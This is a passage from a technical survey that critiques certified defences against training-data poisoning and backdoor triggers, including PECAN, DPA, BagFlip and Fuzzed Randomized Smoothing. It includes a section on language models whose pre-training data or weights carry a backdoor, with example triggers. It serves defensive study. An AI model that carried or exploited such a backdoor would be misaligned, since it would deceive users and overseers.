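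Qiao and colleagues report their largest gains for an attack that changes every class's label to a different one. Against this attack, RAB scores 0.2% on triggered MNIST images at radius zero, and Cert-SSBD again scores 46.3%. Training noise that barely changed is unlikely to explain this difference. They also found that ImageNette ensembles did better when all 200 models used fitted noise than when only 150 or none did. If the training noise was nearly the same in each case, something else must have differed between the ensembles.

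The largest reported radius is 2, which is too small to cover the MNIST attack in these experiments. The attacker alters 10% of the training images by adding a pattern of size 0.1 to each. If the training set contains all 12,665 of MNIST's 0s and 1s, covering the attack would require a radius of about 3.6. As with RAB, the certificate also does not cover the false labels or the trigger on the test image.

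Cert-SSBD doesn't reduce the number of training runs. On one GPU, training takes about 27 minutes for the 1,000 MNIST models, 122 minutes for the 1,000 CIFAR-10 models and 109 minutes for the 200 ImageNette models. These times are within 2% of RAB's per model. Certifying the ImageNette test set takes 35 minutes instead of 13, and almost all of the extra time goes to the step that never changed a result. Fitting the test noise for ImageNette takes another 14 minutes.

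### A poisoned language model

Someone who downloads a pretrained language model has no access to its pre-training data, so they can't randomise it. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where an attacker has poisoned that data or the resulting weights, and a defender fine-tunes the model on clean data. Its method, Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing (FRS), randomises the weights instead of the training set.

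1. Fine-tune the downloaded model once. After every update, add a little Gaussian noise to the weights of the ten layers nearest the output.
2. Make 20 copies of the fine-tuned model and add fresh noise to the same layers of each copy.
3. Search the test text for segments that might contain a trigger.
4. Randomly alter the text for each copy, mostly in those segments, and take the majority vote.

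The search is modeled on fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many altered inputs to find bugs. It begins with the whole text and repeatedly splits it into smaller segments. At each step, it inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps words in a segment and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. Monte Carlo tree search directs more of the trials to segments where earlier changes had a large effect.

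He and colleagues show three examples, including the film review "It's a mn charming and often affecting journey", where "mn" is the trigger. With ten trials, the search picked out exactly the trigger in this review and in one of the other two examples. With three trials, it found larger segments that contained the trigger.

### What the language-model certificate covers

The certificate is meant to cover any insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps in up to a share R of the test text's tokens (words or pieces of words). It has no limit on the amount of poison in the pre-training data. It appears much stronger than the earlier certificates because He and colleagues assume that, on a text without a trigger, the smoothed model gives the same answer as an unpoisoned model.

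Backdoor attackers usually try to preserve normal behaviour, so the assumption may often hold. But a certificate should also cover attackers who don't. He and colleagues say that a small enough learning rate makes the assumption approximately true, but it also keeps the model closer to the poisoned weights. The guarantee that remains to be proved is essentially an evasion guarantee for a model that may contain a backdoor.

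For a text of L tokens, their condition for a fully trained model is

p − (1 − ω^(RL)) > 1/2

Here p is the lower bound on the correct class's vote share, and ω is the probability of randomising each trigger token. The term in brackets is the chance that at least one trigger token survives. If all 20 copies agree, p is 0.861 at 95% confidence. To certify against a seven-token trigger, the defender must then randomise each of its tokens with a probability of about 94%.

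Randomising the whole text that heavily would destroy most of its meaning, so the search matters. Suppose uniform randomisation would change each token with a probability of 90%, and the search lets the defender raise this to 95% around the trigger. The certified radius then roughly doubles, according to the formula from He and colleagues. But if the search misses the trigger, the lower probability used for the rest of the text applies, and the radius shrinks. They acknowledge that the search is heuristic and may miss unfamiliar triggers. A certificate against every change within R can't depend on such a search succeeding.

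The search also causes a problem similar to Cert-SSBD's, because the defender may randomise different parts of a clean text and its triggered version. The theorem doesn't address this difference. As written, it takes p from votes on the triggered text. If the correct class has more than half of those votes, the majority vote on that text is already correct, so the condition adds no guarantee for any other text.

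### Results on text

He and colleagues tested FRS on models ranging in size from BERT-base (110 million parameters) to LLaMA3-8B (8 billion). For LLaMA3-8B, they trained only 35 million added parameters and left most of the original weights frozen. The models classified film reviews by sentiment (SST-2), detected offensive language (OffensEval) and sorted news articles by topic (AG's News).

The certified baseline was TextGuard, a 2023 method that divides the words of each text among several models. The table shows the share of triggered texts that each defended model assigned to the attacker's class under the strongest of the three attacks.

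| | SST-2 | OffensEval | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, TextGuard | 52.6% | 52.1% | 46.0% |
| BERT-base, FRS | 45.1% | 42.6% | 37.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B, TextGuard | 30.0% | 31.0% | 29.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B, FRS | 26.8% | 24.3% | 23.7% |

Some of these texts presumably already belonged to the attacker's class, because for BERT-base on SST-2, attack success with FRS (45.1%) and accuracy on the triggered texts (73.3%) add up to more than 100%. FRS did better than TextGuard in every case here, but its lead was smaller on the larger model.

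The next table gives the certified accuracy of FRS when the attacker may change a given share of the tokens, followed by the largest radius that He and colleagues report for any test text.

| | SST-2 | OffensEval | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of tokens | 78.9% | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| 30% of tokens | 67.2% | 71.0% | 64.2% |
| 50% of tokens | 53.8% | 57.9% | 51.3% |
| Largest radius | 48.6% | 53.8% | 42.4% |

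These two sets of results contradict each other. If no AG's News text has a radius above 42.4%, certified accuracy at 50% should be zero, not 51.3%. The SST-2 results and TextGuard's reported figures have the same inconsistency, so at least one of the two sets must measure something other than a certified radius.

Certificates for half of the tokens would be suspicious anyway. Joining the first five tokens of a ten-token positive review to the last five of a ten-token negative review gives a text within five replacements of each. If both reviews had a 50% certificate, the model would have to classify the new text as both positive and negative.

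Even much smaller radii can be undesirable for text. In one experiment, He and colleagues use the word "not" as a trigger, turning "The movie is worth watching" into "The movie is not worth watching". They count it as a success when the defended model still calls the second sentence positive, but an honest reviewer who wrote that sentence would get the wrong label. A small change in pixels rarely changes the correct label for an image, whereas a text certificate that covers any one-word change can force the model to ignore a real change in meaning.

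FRS can also defend models that generate text. On LLaMA3-8B, it reduced attack success from 92.3% to 28.4% in story continuation and from 89.7% to 25.7% in dialogue. These reductions were measured against particular attacks. The theorem doesn't certify generated text because it applies to a vote among fixed classes.

### What the efficiency claim compares

The usual approach with 20 models would require 20 fine-tuning runs on randomised data, whereas FRS needs one. Further votes require only new noise and forward passes, so the defender could collect far more than 20. If all copies voted the same way, increasing their number from 20 to 1,000 would raise the 95% lower bound on the vote share from 0.861 to 0.997.

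But noise in the weights is not a proven substitute for noise in the training data. He et al. argue that the two are approximately equivalent because the average update during fine-tuning is about the same. A certificate, however, depends on how often the models vote for each class, and two sets of models with the same average weights can vote very differently. The final step of their proof also assumes, rather than shows, that adding noise to the finished model has about the same effect as fine-tuning it on noisy data. Even if that were true, the fine-tuning data is clean in this threat model, so randomising it would not hide the poison in the pre-training data.

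The study by He and colleagues doesn't measure how much time FRS saves over other defences. It compares FRS with TextGuard on accuracy and attack success, using the same number of base models for each. The only timing it reports is for searching and randomising the texts, at about 210 texts per second, and it gives no equivalent figure for any other method. The whole study took about 2,400 GPU-hours, but this total isn't broken down by defence.

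## A deterministic alternative: PECAN

PECAN divides the training data by a fixed rule instead of sampling it at random, so the defender can count how many models an attacker could have affected. Zhang and colleagues built it by combining two existing tools, deep partition aggregation (DPA) to handle the poisoned training data and a neural network verifier to handle the trigger.

### Counting the poisoned models

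Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, build the ensemble in three steps.

1. Use a hash of each training example's content to place the example in one of m parts. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by m and take the remainder.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Have every model classify the test input, and predict the class with the most votes. A tie goes to the class with the lower index.

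Adding or removing a training example alters only one part, so it can change at most one vote. That can cut the leading class's margin by two, because the leading class loses a vote and a rival gains it. If the leading class has n_A votes and its closest rival has n_B, the prediction withstands

r = ⌊(n_A − n_B − t) / 2⌋

insertions or deletions, rounded down, where t is 1 if a tie would go to the rival and 0 otherwise. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because it removes the original from one part and may add the new version to another.

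The argument works only if training on the same part always produces the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part before training and fix the random seed. The certificate then has no sampling error and no alpha. The defender also doesn't need to keep the division secret, because the proof assumes the attacker can put each poisoned example wherever it does the most damage.

The table gives their results. The median radius is the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

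| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

As with bagging, the defender trades the size of each training set against the number of models. Nine changes on CIFAR-10 amount to four replaced images out of 50,000, so the certificate is still small even without sampling error. Training the 1,200 MNIST models one after another would take about 6.6 hours on one GPU, and the 50 CIFAR-10 models about 75 minutes.

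The radius is much larger if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn from all of the images without their labels. Levine and Feizi certified a median of 392 label flips on CIFAR-10 with 89% accuracy, compared with 175 for Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear classifier. Levine and Feizi assign each image to a part without looking at its label, so a flipped label affects one part and counts as one change.

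### Checking each model against the trigger

DPA protects against a backdoor only if the trigger would fail on models trained without poisoned data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out. PECAN removes this assumption by running a verifier on each model to try to prove that no trigger allowed by the threat model changes its prediction.

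Zhang and colleagues use a verifier called CROWN-IBP, which calculates bounds on the network's outputs over all the permitted inputs at once. A model passes if the bounds guarantee that the same class always wins. The bounds are wider than the true range of outputs, so some stable models fail. Zhang and colleagues also use CROWN-IBP during training, which makes more of the models pass.

PECAN predicts the class with the most votes, whether or not the models pass, but it needs three counts for the certificate:

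- N1, the models that vote for the leading class and pass
- N2, the models that vote for the runner-up and pass
- N3, all the models that fail, whichever class they vote for

An attacker who changes r training examples can affect at most r of the models that passed. In the worst case, all r of them switch from the leading class to the runner-up, and so do all the models that failed the check. The leading class then keeps at least N1 − r votes, and the runner-up has at most N2 + r + N3. The leading class still wins if

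N1 − r ≥ N2 + r + N3 + t

which gives the certified radius

r = ⌊(N1 − N2 − N3 − t) / 2⌋

If the number inside the brackets is negative, there is no certificate.

For example, suppose 100 models classify an image of a stop sign. Ninety vote "stop", of which 80 pass the check, and ten vote "speed limit", of which six pass. So N1 = 80, N2 = 6 and N3 = 14. If a tie would go to "speed limit", the radius is (80 − 6 − 14 − 1)/2, which rounds down to 29. After 29 changes, "stop" still has at least 51 votes and "speed limit" at most 49. After 30, the vote could be tied.

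DPA alone would give a radius of 39 for the same votes. PECAN's radius is ten lower because ten models voted "stop" but failed the check. Each unverified vote for the leading class lowers the number of poisoned training examples the certificate can tolerate by one.

The published formula seems to contain a mistake when there are more than two classes. It sets N2 to the number of verified votes for the runner-up in the overall vote, but another class may have more verified votes. Suppose 20 verified models vote for class A, five unverified models vote for B, and four verified models vote for C. The formula gives a radius of (20 − 0 − 5)/2, which rounds down to 7. But seven poisoned examples could switch seven of A's models to C, and the five unverified models could also switch to C, which would then win by 16 votes to 13. Setting N2 to the largest number of verified votes for any rival class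 fixes this and lowers the radius here to 5. The malware test below has only two classes and isn't affected. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results could be slightly too high if the code follows the formula as printed.

### The comparison with BagFlip

Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN and BagFlip against an attacker who can change one feature in each poisoned training example and one in the test input. On images, a feature is one pixel value. They chose the number of parts so that each PECAN model trained on as many examples as a BagFlip model, or half as many. On MNIST, they also tested a 3,000-part version.

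The third column is the poisoning fraction that PECAN could certify if every model agreed and passed the check, counting each replacement as two changes. The last column is the range in which PECAN's measured certified accuracy was higher than BagFlip's.

| Dataset | Parts | Highest R possible for PECAN | PECAN ahead of BagFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 600 | 0.25% | up to R = 0.23% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 0.5% | up to R = 0.39% |
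| MNIST | 3,000 | 1.25% | up to R = 0.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 or 100 | 0.025% or 0.05% | throughout |
| EMBER | 200 or 400 | 0.008% or 0.017% | throughout |

On MNIST, PECAN does better than BagFlip against small amounts of poison, but BagFlip still certifies some images between R = 0.98% and R = 1.63%, where PECAN certifies none.

PECAN clearly outperforms BagFlip on CIFAR-10 and EMBER, but BagFlip certified no CIFAR-10 images and very little on EMBER. On CIFAR-10, PECAN can certify against at most 12 replaced images when the training set is split into 50 parts, or 25 when it is split into 100. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its certified radii are small on these datasets.

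Zhang and colleagues blame BagFlip's failure on noise. BagFlip can randomise 20% of the pixels on MNIST, but only 5% of the features on CIFAR-10 and EMBER without losing too much accuracy. The limited number of sampled models contributes too. With 5% noise and the four levels per pixel value that they used for CIFAR-10, certifying against a one-pixel trigger requires a vote share of about 0.991, even with no poisoned training data. After the correction for ten classes and 10,000 test images, 1,000 unanimous models give a lower bound of only 0.982, so BagFlip couldn't have certified a single CIFAR-10 image at this noise level. About 2,100 unanimous models would have been enough for the trigger alone, but probably few photographs would get such a one-sided vote from models trained on noisy data.

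The two methods also used different networks. BagFlip used a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, while PECAN used plain four-layer networks because CROWN-IBP fails more often on deeper ones. This probably put PECAN at a disadvantage in accuracy, although their normal accuracy was similar. PECAN is also more restricted than BagFlip, which works with any learner.

Zhang and colleagues correctly argue that PECAN's guarantee is harder to prove, because it also covers inserted and deleted examples. Its certificate for 150 replacements, for instance, also covers 300 pure insertions. But BagFlip's threat model allows only replacements, and under that model PECAN could have divided the training data more simply. If every training example had an identifier that the attacker couldn't change, the defender could assign examples to parts by identifier. A replacement would then affect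 one part instead of two, and every radius measured in replacements would roughly double. PECAN counts a replacement twice because its hash depends on the example's content, although Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference in how the two methods count changes to BagFlip's use of randomness.

### Seconds against hours

In the introduction to the PECAN paper, Zhang and colleagues say that computing the certificate takes hours with BagFlip and a few seconds with PECAN. BagFlip spends those hours building a one-off table that converts votes into radii. The PECAN paper gives the time for MNIST as 8 hours, whereas their earlier BagFlip paper gave 2 hours. PECAN does the conversion with only the formula above, which takes almost no time.

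Neither figure includes training time. The PECAN paper gives no training time for BagFlip, but the same authors had reported one earlier, which allows a rough comparison for MNIST on one GPU.

| | Models | Training | Preparing the conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagFlip | 1,000 | 16 hours | 2 or 8 hours |
| PECAN | 600 | 5.0 hours | none |
| PECAN | 1,200 | 5.9 hours | none |
| PECAN | 3,000 | 10.5 hours | none |

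In total, PECAN with 600 parts is about four or five times as fast as BagFlip, and with 3,000 parts it is about twice as fast. This speedup is real but much smaller than the difference between hours and seconds, and some of it probably comes from the simpler networks.

Unlike BagFlip, PECAN also has to run the verifier on every model for every new input. Zhang and colleagues don't report this time separately for MNIST, where it must be short, but it can be very long for larger networks. A more precise verifier, αβ-CROWN, took 42 minutes to check one input from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, on 100 ResNets. At that rate, certifying 10,000 images would take almost 10 months. Zhang and colleagues call this computationally infeasible for now and suggest sharing intermediate results between the models.

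### The malware test

Zhang and colleagues also ran PECAN against an actual backdoor attack on EMBER, a dataset with 600,000 training programs. The attacker gives some harmless training programs unusual values in the features that most influence the classifier, which learns to treat these values as a sign of harmless software. The attacker then gives malware the same values. In the main test, the attacker altered 0.1% of the training set (600 programs) and could change up to three features in each program.

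PECAN used 3,000 parts, and the test counted a prediction only if its certificate covered 600 replacements. Attack success fell from 66.37% to 1.18%. The table shows the results for malware with triggers. Isolation forest is an uncertified defence that removes unusual training examples.

| Defence | Called harmless | Called malware | No certified answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 33.6% | – |
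| Isolation forest | 36.3% | 63.7% | – |
| CROWN-IBP alone | 6.6% | 29.1% | 64.4% |
| DPA alone | 24.9% | 19.6% | 55.5% |
| PECAN | 1.2% | 21.4% | 77.4% |
| PECAN, always answering | 25.5% | 74.5% | – |

Much of the fall comes from PECAN abstaining. If it has to classify every program, 25.5% of the triggered malware gets through, still less than the 36.3% for isolation forest, the best of the five uncertified defences. Isolation forest removed almost 74,000 training programs, but only 146 of the 600 poisoned ones.

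When PECAN does certify an answer, though, the answer is wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 56% for DPA. The attack stays within the limits that PECAN's certificate covers, so these answers would have been the same without it. The remaining 1.2% are therefore ordinary mistakes that the attack didn't cause.

DPA's result shows why a defence has to cover the trigger. DPA gave a certified answer of "harmless" for only 2.0% of the malware without triggers, but for 24.9% with them. To certify an answer against 600 replacements, about 2,700 of the 3,000 models have to give the same answer, and the poisoned programs can be in at most 600 parts. So for each of these errors, at least 2,100 models with no poisoned training data classified the malware as harmless. The trigger works on these models as an ordinary evasion attack.

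The 90% requirement is also why PECAN so often gives no answer, since the models must pass the check as well as agree. Assigning programs to parts by a fixed identifier would lower the requirement to 70% in this test, because the attacker only altered existing programs.

A malware scanner that uses PECAN has to either allow or block the files that get no certified answer. If it allows them, 79% of the triggered malware gets in. If it blocks them, it blocks 46% of harmless programs, including the 5% that PECAN wrongly certifies as malware. An undefended classifier wrongly flags about 2% of harmless programs.

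Another certified defence, feature partition aggregation, did better than PECAN in the main test. It gives each model a different group of features instead of different training examples, and it correctly certified 34% of the triggered malware and 91% of the harmless programs. When the attacker used three different triggers, it certified only 13% of the triggered malware, while PECAN certified 27%. It also doesn't cover attacks that change labels or insert or delete examples.

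### Is determinism the advantage?

Comparing DPA with bagging, without the trigger, separates the effect of determinism from that of the verifier. In this comparison, each model gets 100 of the 60,000 MNIST training images, so DPA has 600 parts, while bagging can draw as many random bags as the defender is willing to train on. The table shows the largest certified number of changes of each type, for two classes and one test input. For bagging, alpha is 0.001, and for DPA, ties go to the leading class.

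| Type of change | 600 parts, all agree | 1,000 bags, all agree | 600 parts, 60% agree | 1,000 bags, 60% agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions only | 300 | 413 | 60 | 58 |
| Deletions only | 300 | 2,516 | 60 | 64 |
| Replacements | 150 | 406 | 30 | 31 |

When the models all agree, bagging certifies more changes of every type, even after allowing for sampling error. The difference is largest for deletions, which have little effect on random bags.

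For insertions, the difference arises because several poisoned images can land in the same bag. In DPA's worst case, each one lands in a different part, so 300 can affect half the models. With random bags, some contain several, so 300 affect only about 39% of the bags on average. Levine and Feizi argue that this effect is small, which is true for small attacks. In their example, with 50 labels per model and 200 flipped labels, the attacker affects 16.7% of the models with fixed parts and 15.4% with random subsets. The difference grows as the attacker poisons more of the data.

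The double counting widens the gap for replacements. Assigning images by a fixed identifier would raise DPA's figure from 150 to 300, still below 406.

Determinism does help when the vote is close and the defender can train only a few models. If bagging also used 600 models, it would certify 400 replacements with a unanimous vote, but only 22 with a 60% vote, where DPA would certify 30. On CIFAR-10, with 50 models, 1,000 images per model and an 80% vote, DPA certifies seven replacements and bagging four.

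This fits the published results on CIFAR-10, where votes are often close. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, report that DPA certifies over 46% of test images against 10 insertions or deletions and about 34% against 20. Methods with random subsets certify less than 40% and 25%, respectively. They note that the random methods cover a somewhat more general attacker, so the comparison isn't exact.

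PECAN's verifier could also be used on models trained on random bags instead of fixed parts. A defender would run it on each model and count only the models that vote for the leading class and pass. If p is the lower bound on the share of such models and q is the chance that a bag contains a poisoned example, the leading class keeps at least p − q of the vote under any permitted trigger. With 1,000 models that all agree and pass, this would certify 406 replacements on MNIST together with the trigger, compared with 150 for PECAN with parts of the same size. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this combination. The calculation suggests that PECAN's advantage over BagFlip on photographs and malware comes mostly from verifying the models instead of adding noise to the data, and less from being deterministic.

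### Larger radii from the same data

Wang, Levine and Feizi's Finite Aggregation trains d times as many models as DPA, each on the same amount of data as in DPA. It splits the training set into smaller pieces and gives each piece to d models. A poisoned example still reaches the same share of the models, but some of those models already vote against the leading class, so the attacker gains less from them. If all the models agree, the method does no better than DPA.

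Finite Aggregation's improvements are modest for the computation they take. With d = 32, certified accuracy rose by at most 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on a dataset of German traffic signs. On MNIST, the certified radius grew for 58% of the test images, by an average of 18 changes. That took 38,400 models, which would take almost nine days to train on one GPU at the speed Levine and Feizi reported. On CIFAR-10, with 1,600 models, the radius grew for 38% of the images, by an average of 1.2 changes. Zhang and colleagues suggest using Finite Aggregation to improve PECAN, but each extra model would also have to be verified for every input.

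*Run-Off Election* (2023) can certify a larger radius than DPA with the same models by adding a second vote. The first vote picks the two leading classes, and each model then votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Suppose 45 of 100 models vote for A, 30 for B and 25 for other classes. DPA's certified radius is seven changes. If 20 of those 25 models score A higher than B, the second vote is 65 to 35, and the radius could rise to 15, provided the attacker can't change the prediction with fewer changes by altering which classes reach the second vote. With only two classes, as in malware detection, the second vote is identical to the first and doesn't increase the radius.

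Dividing the data differently may not improve robustness much further. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, DPA and Finite Aggregation are already within a constant factor of the best possible robustness to trigger-less poisoning, as long as they use the most data-efficient learner. The constant could still matter in practice, but a much larger radius would probably require models that learn well from fewer examples.

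## How far the certificates fall short of real robustness

A certified radius can be small for four reasons. The defender may have trained too few models to estimate the vote shares precisely. The proof may use approximations that reduce the radius. The proof may also assume the worst learner that fits the votes, although the actual learner would resist the attack better. Or the model may really be that easy to poison, in which case a better proof can't increase the radius.

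### Dividing up the shortfall

Bagging on MNIST shows how much the first and third reasons can matter. With bags of 100 images, two classes and a 60% vote among 1,000 models, sampling error halves the certified radius, from 63 replaced images to 31. Bagging's certificate is tight, but it assumes that a single poisoned image in a bag is enough to change a model's vote. If the defender could prove that changing a vote always takes at least two, the prediction would withstand about 320 replacements. The worst-case assumption may therefore reduce the radius far more than sampling error does. The size of that reduction depends on how often one poisoned image in a bag of 100 changes a model's vote.

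Approximations in the proof are hard to avoid when the defender combines several kinds of randomness. Rose and Oprea draw a random subset and then add noise to the features, the labels and the test input. There are a huge number of possible subsets, each with its own noise distribution, so the usual Neyman–Pearson calculation is impractical. They instead use f-divergences to bound how far the attack can shift the distribution of the randomised data, and certify the prediction against every distribution within that bound, including some that no attacker could produce.

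The loss depends on which divergences the proof uses. With Gaussian noise, two classes and 1,000 unanimous models, the tight calculation certifies a total change of up to 2.46 standard deviations. A proof using only the best-known divergence, Kullback–Leibler, would certify up to 1.90. The hockey-stick divergences can give the tight result, but they are harder to calculate for complicated schemes.

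| Reason for a small radius | What can reduce it |
|---|---|
| Sampling error | More models; an exact vote share, as for nearest neighbours; fixed parts, as in DPA and PECAN |
| Approximations in the proof | The full privacy profile in place of group privacy; keeping every outcome in BagFlip; a more precise verifier in PECAN |
| Worst-case learner | PECAN's verifier, for the trigger only; analysing the actual training run |
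| Real fragility | Voting over small subsets; learners that need less data; trusted pretrained features |

Voting over subsets belongs in the last row because it changes the model as well as the proof. An ensemble whose members are each trained on a small subset is probably harder to poison than one network trained on all the data, even without a certificate.

### Why attacks don't measure the looseness

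Attacking a defended model gives only an upper limit on its robustness, because a better attack might do more damage. The gap between the model's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy therefore doesn't show exactly how loose the certificate is. RAB certified 23.5% of the triggered MNIST digits and classified 41.2% correctly, so its accuracy under the worst permitted attack lies somewhere between the two. The gap could come from a loose certificate, a weak attack, or both.

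Published attack results seem too favourable to the defender. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers almost never test against an attacker who knows about the defence. Most evaluations use simple, visible triggers and attacks that change the labels, and over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. When Abad and colleagues retested some of the defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, those defences did substantially worse.

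Telling whether a weak certificate reflects a loose proof or a fragile model therefore requires knowing the true worst case, or at least having a proof that accounts for how the actual learner trains.

### Bounding the weights during training

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin et al., 2025) uses a single training run instead of a vote. For every weight in the network, it calculates a range wide enough to contain the value that training on any permitted version of the data would produce.

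1. Start from the network's initial weights, so that each range contains a single value.
2. For each example in the next batch, calculate the lowest and highest gradient that any weights within the current ranges could produce, allowing for the attacker's changes.
3. For each weight, assume that the attacker alters the n examples that shift it the most.
4. Update both ends of the range and move on to the next batch.

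After training, a prediction is certified if every combination of weights within the ranges gives the same class. To cover a trigger, the calculation must also allow for changes to the test input. If the attacker can replace whole examples, the defender must cap each gradient during training, because an arbitrary example could otherwise have an unlimited effect.

The certificate has no sampling error, and calculating the ranges typically adds less than twice the normal training time. But the certificate applies only to training with the same initial weights, data order and settings.

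The ranges can be much too wide. The method lets the attacker choose a different set of n examples for every weight, although the examples that most affect one weight are usually not the ones that most affect another. It also allows n altered examples in every batch. The ranges can never narrow, because each update subtracts the highest gradient from the lower end and the lowest gradient from the upper end. Further training might bring a poisoned model back towards the clean one, but the calculation can't account for this. Sosnin and colleagues often needed large batches or few passes over the data to get useful guarantees.

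They measured the excess on a problem small enough to solve exactly, with 128 training points in two interlocking crescents, a classifier with ten weights, and an attacker who could flip one label. The exact method treats the whole training run as an optimisation problem and finds the lowest and highest value each weight could reach. The problem involves yes-or-no choices, such as which label the attacker flips, and products of unknown quantities, such as weights and activations. Approximating either makes the problem simpler in principle. The table gives the combined width of the ten ranges.

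| Yes-or-no choices | Products | Combined width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ranges, as above | | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Approximate | Approximate | 207.7 | 2.6 minutes |
| Approximate | Exact | 201.9 | 9.2 hours |
| Exact | Approximate | 16.6 | 2.5 hours |
| Exact | Exact | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Sosnin and colleagues also trained a model for every possible label flip, and each end of every exact range matched one of these models. The simple ranges are therefore 22 times too wide in total, entirely because of approximations. Most of the excess comes from letting the solver treat the yes-or-no choices as fractions, which allows attacks that no one could carry out, such as flipping a tenth of each of ten labels.

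Many changes to the weights leave a prediction unchanged, so a 22-fold excess in the weights doesn't mean that the certified radius is 22 times too small. The figure also doesn't apply directly to randomized smoothing, which uses a different proof.

Sosnin and colleagues compared their simple ranges with DPA on MNIST, assuming an attacker who flips labels. DPA's guarantees were stronger in every case they tested, but it needed about 20 hours to train 3,000 models, while their certificates took a few seconds to calculate. Their method certifies a single network, whereas DPA certifies a vote, so their weaker guarantees may reflect loose ranges, a more fragile model or both.

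A certificate gives only a lower limit on accuracy, so low certified accuracy doesn't prove that a model is vulnerable. In another experiment, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a network on retinal scans. With no poisoned training data, certified accuracy on triggered images fell below 50% when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.009. They conclude that the model is vulnerable to such small changes, but they would need an actual attack to show this.

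### Finding the worst attack exactly

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) also includes the final test in the optimisation problem. The solver searches for the poisoned dataset that most damages the trained model's predictions, instead of bounding each weight separately.

Every solution the solver finds is a real poisoned dataset, so it proves that an attacker can do at least that much damage. The solver also calculates an upper limit on the damage any attack could do, and lowers it as the search continues. When this limit equals the damage from the worst attack found, no attack can do more. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate, and it overstates the worst possible damage by at most the difference between the two numbers.

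The datasets had between 80 and 320 training examples, the models had a single linear layer, and each problem had a time limit of one hour. On a set of 100 points in two crescents, the solver proved which attack was worst for up to five flipped labels. There are already about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100. With six or more flips, the solver ran out of time and gave only an upper limit.

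Earlier methods that rely on approximations, including Abstract Gradient Training, certified 0% accuracy in all of these experiments. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets. But the exact results show that relatively few flipped labels were enough to misclassify many of the test points, so even a perfect proof would give these models modest certificates.

Applying the method to the networks in the smoothing experiments seems infeasible for now, because the number of binary variables grows with the number of neurons, the batch size and the number of training steps. A network with two layers of 100 neurons, trained for 100 steps on batches of 100 images, would need about two million binary variables. The published formulation allows for a trigger in the test input, but the experiments cover only attacks on the training data.

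Analysing the learner could also strengthen the certificate from a vote. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining their method with defences like DPA. In the bagging example, a defender could use it to look for models whose vote stays the same when one image in their bag is poisoned. This could raise the number of certified replacements from 63 to as many as 320. Finding such models is difficult, however, because a bag of 100 images is about as small as the datasets on which the approximate methods certified nothing.

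### The lethal dose conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi propose a limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand, including a certified one. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a given input correctly with some fixed probability. They conjecture that altering N/n examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor, is enough to reduce any learner to guessing on that input. The conjecture assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and remove examples.

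Intuitively, if learning takes n examples and one example in n is poisoned, a sample just large enough to learn from will contain one poisoned example on average. The argument can be made more formally with two possible worlds in which the input has different correct labels. Let δ be the total variation distance between their data distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. To tell the worlds apart, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples. But an attacker who changes a fraction δ of the examples on average can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other. If δ is 1% and there are 60,000 examples, the attacker has to change only about 600 of them to leave the learner with no way to tell which label is correct.

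Wang, Levine and Feizi present proofs for three simplified tasks:

- The examples are already sorted into k groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to each group. This takes about k examples, and an attacker can defeat it by relabelling one group, or about N/k examples.
- There are m unrelated inputs, and the learner has to memorise a label for each. This takes about m examples, and the attacker only has to relabel the copies of one input, or about N/m examples.
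- Each class is a round Gaussian cloud, and the learner has to find the nearest centre.

When each part has n examples and the majority is clear, DPA certifies a number of changes proportional to N/n, which is close to the conjectured limit. The limit also applies to backdoor attacks, since adding a trigger can only help the attacker.

Wang, Levine and Feizi tested whether a more data-efficient learner gives a larger radius by training DPA's models with stronger data augmentation, that is, on randomly altered copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, the models reached the same accuracy with half as much data, so the defender could use twice as many parts, and the certified number of changes roughly doubled. On German traffic signs, it more than tripled. Augmentation may not explain the whole gain, because they also trained for three to five times as many passes over the data and used smaller batches.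 Even doubled, DPA's median radius of nine on CIFAR-10 would be only about 18 changes in a training set of 50,000 images.

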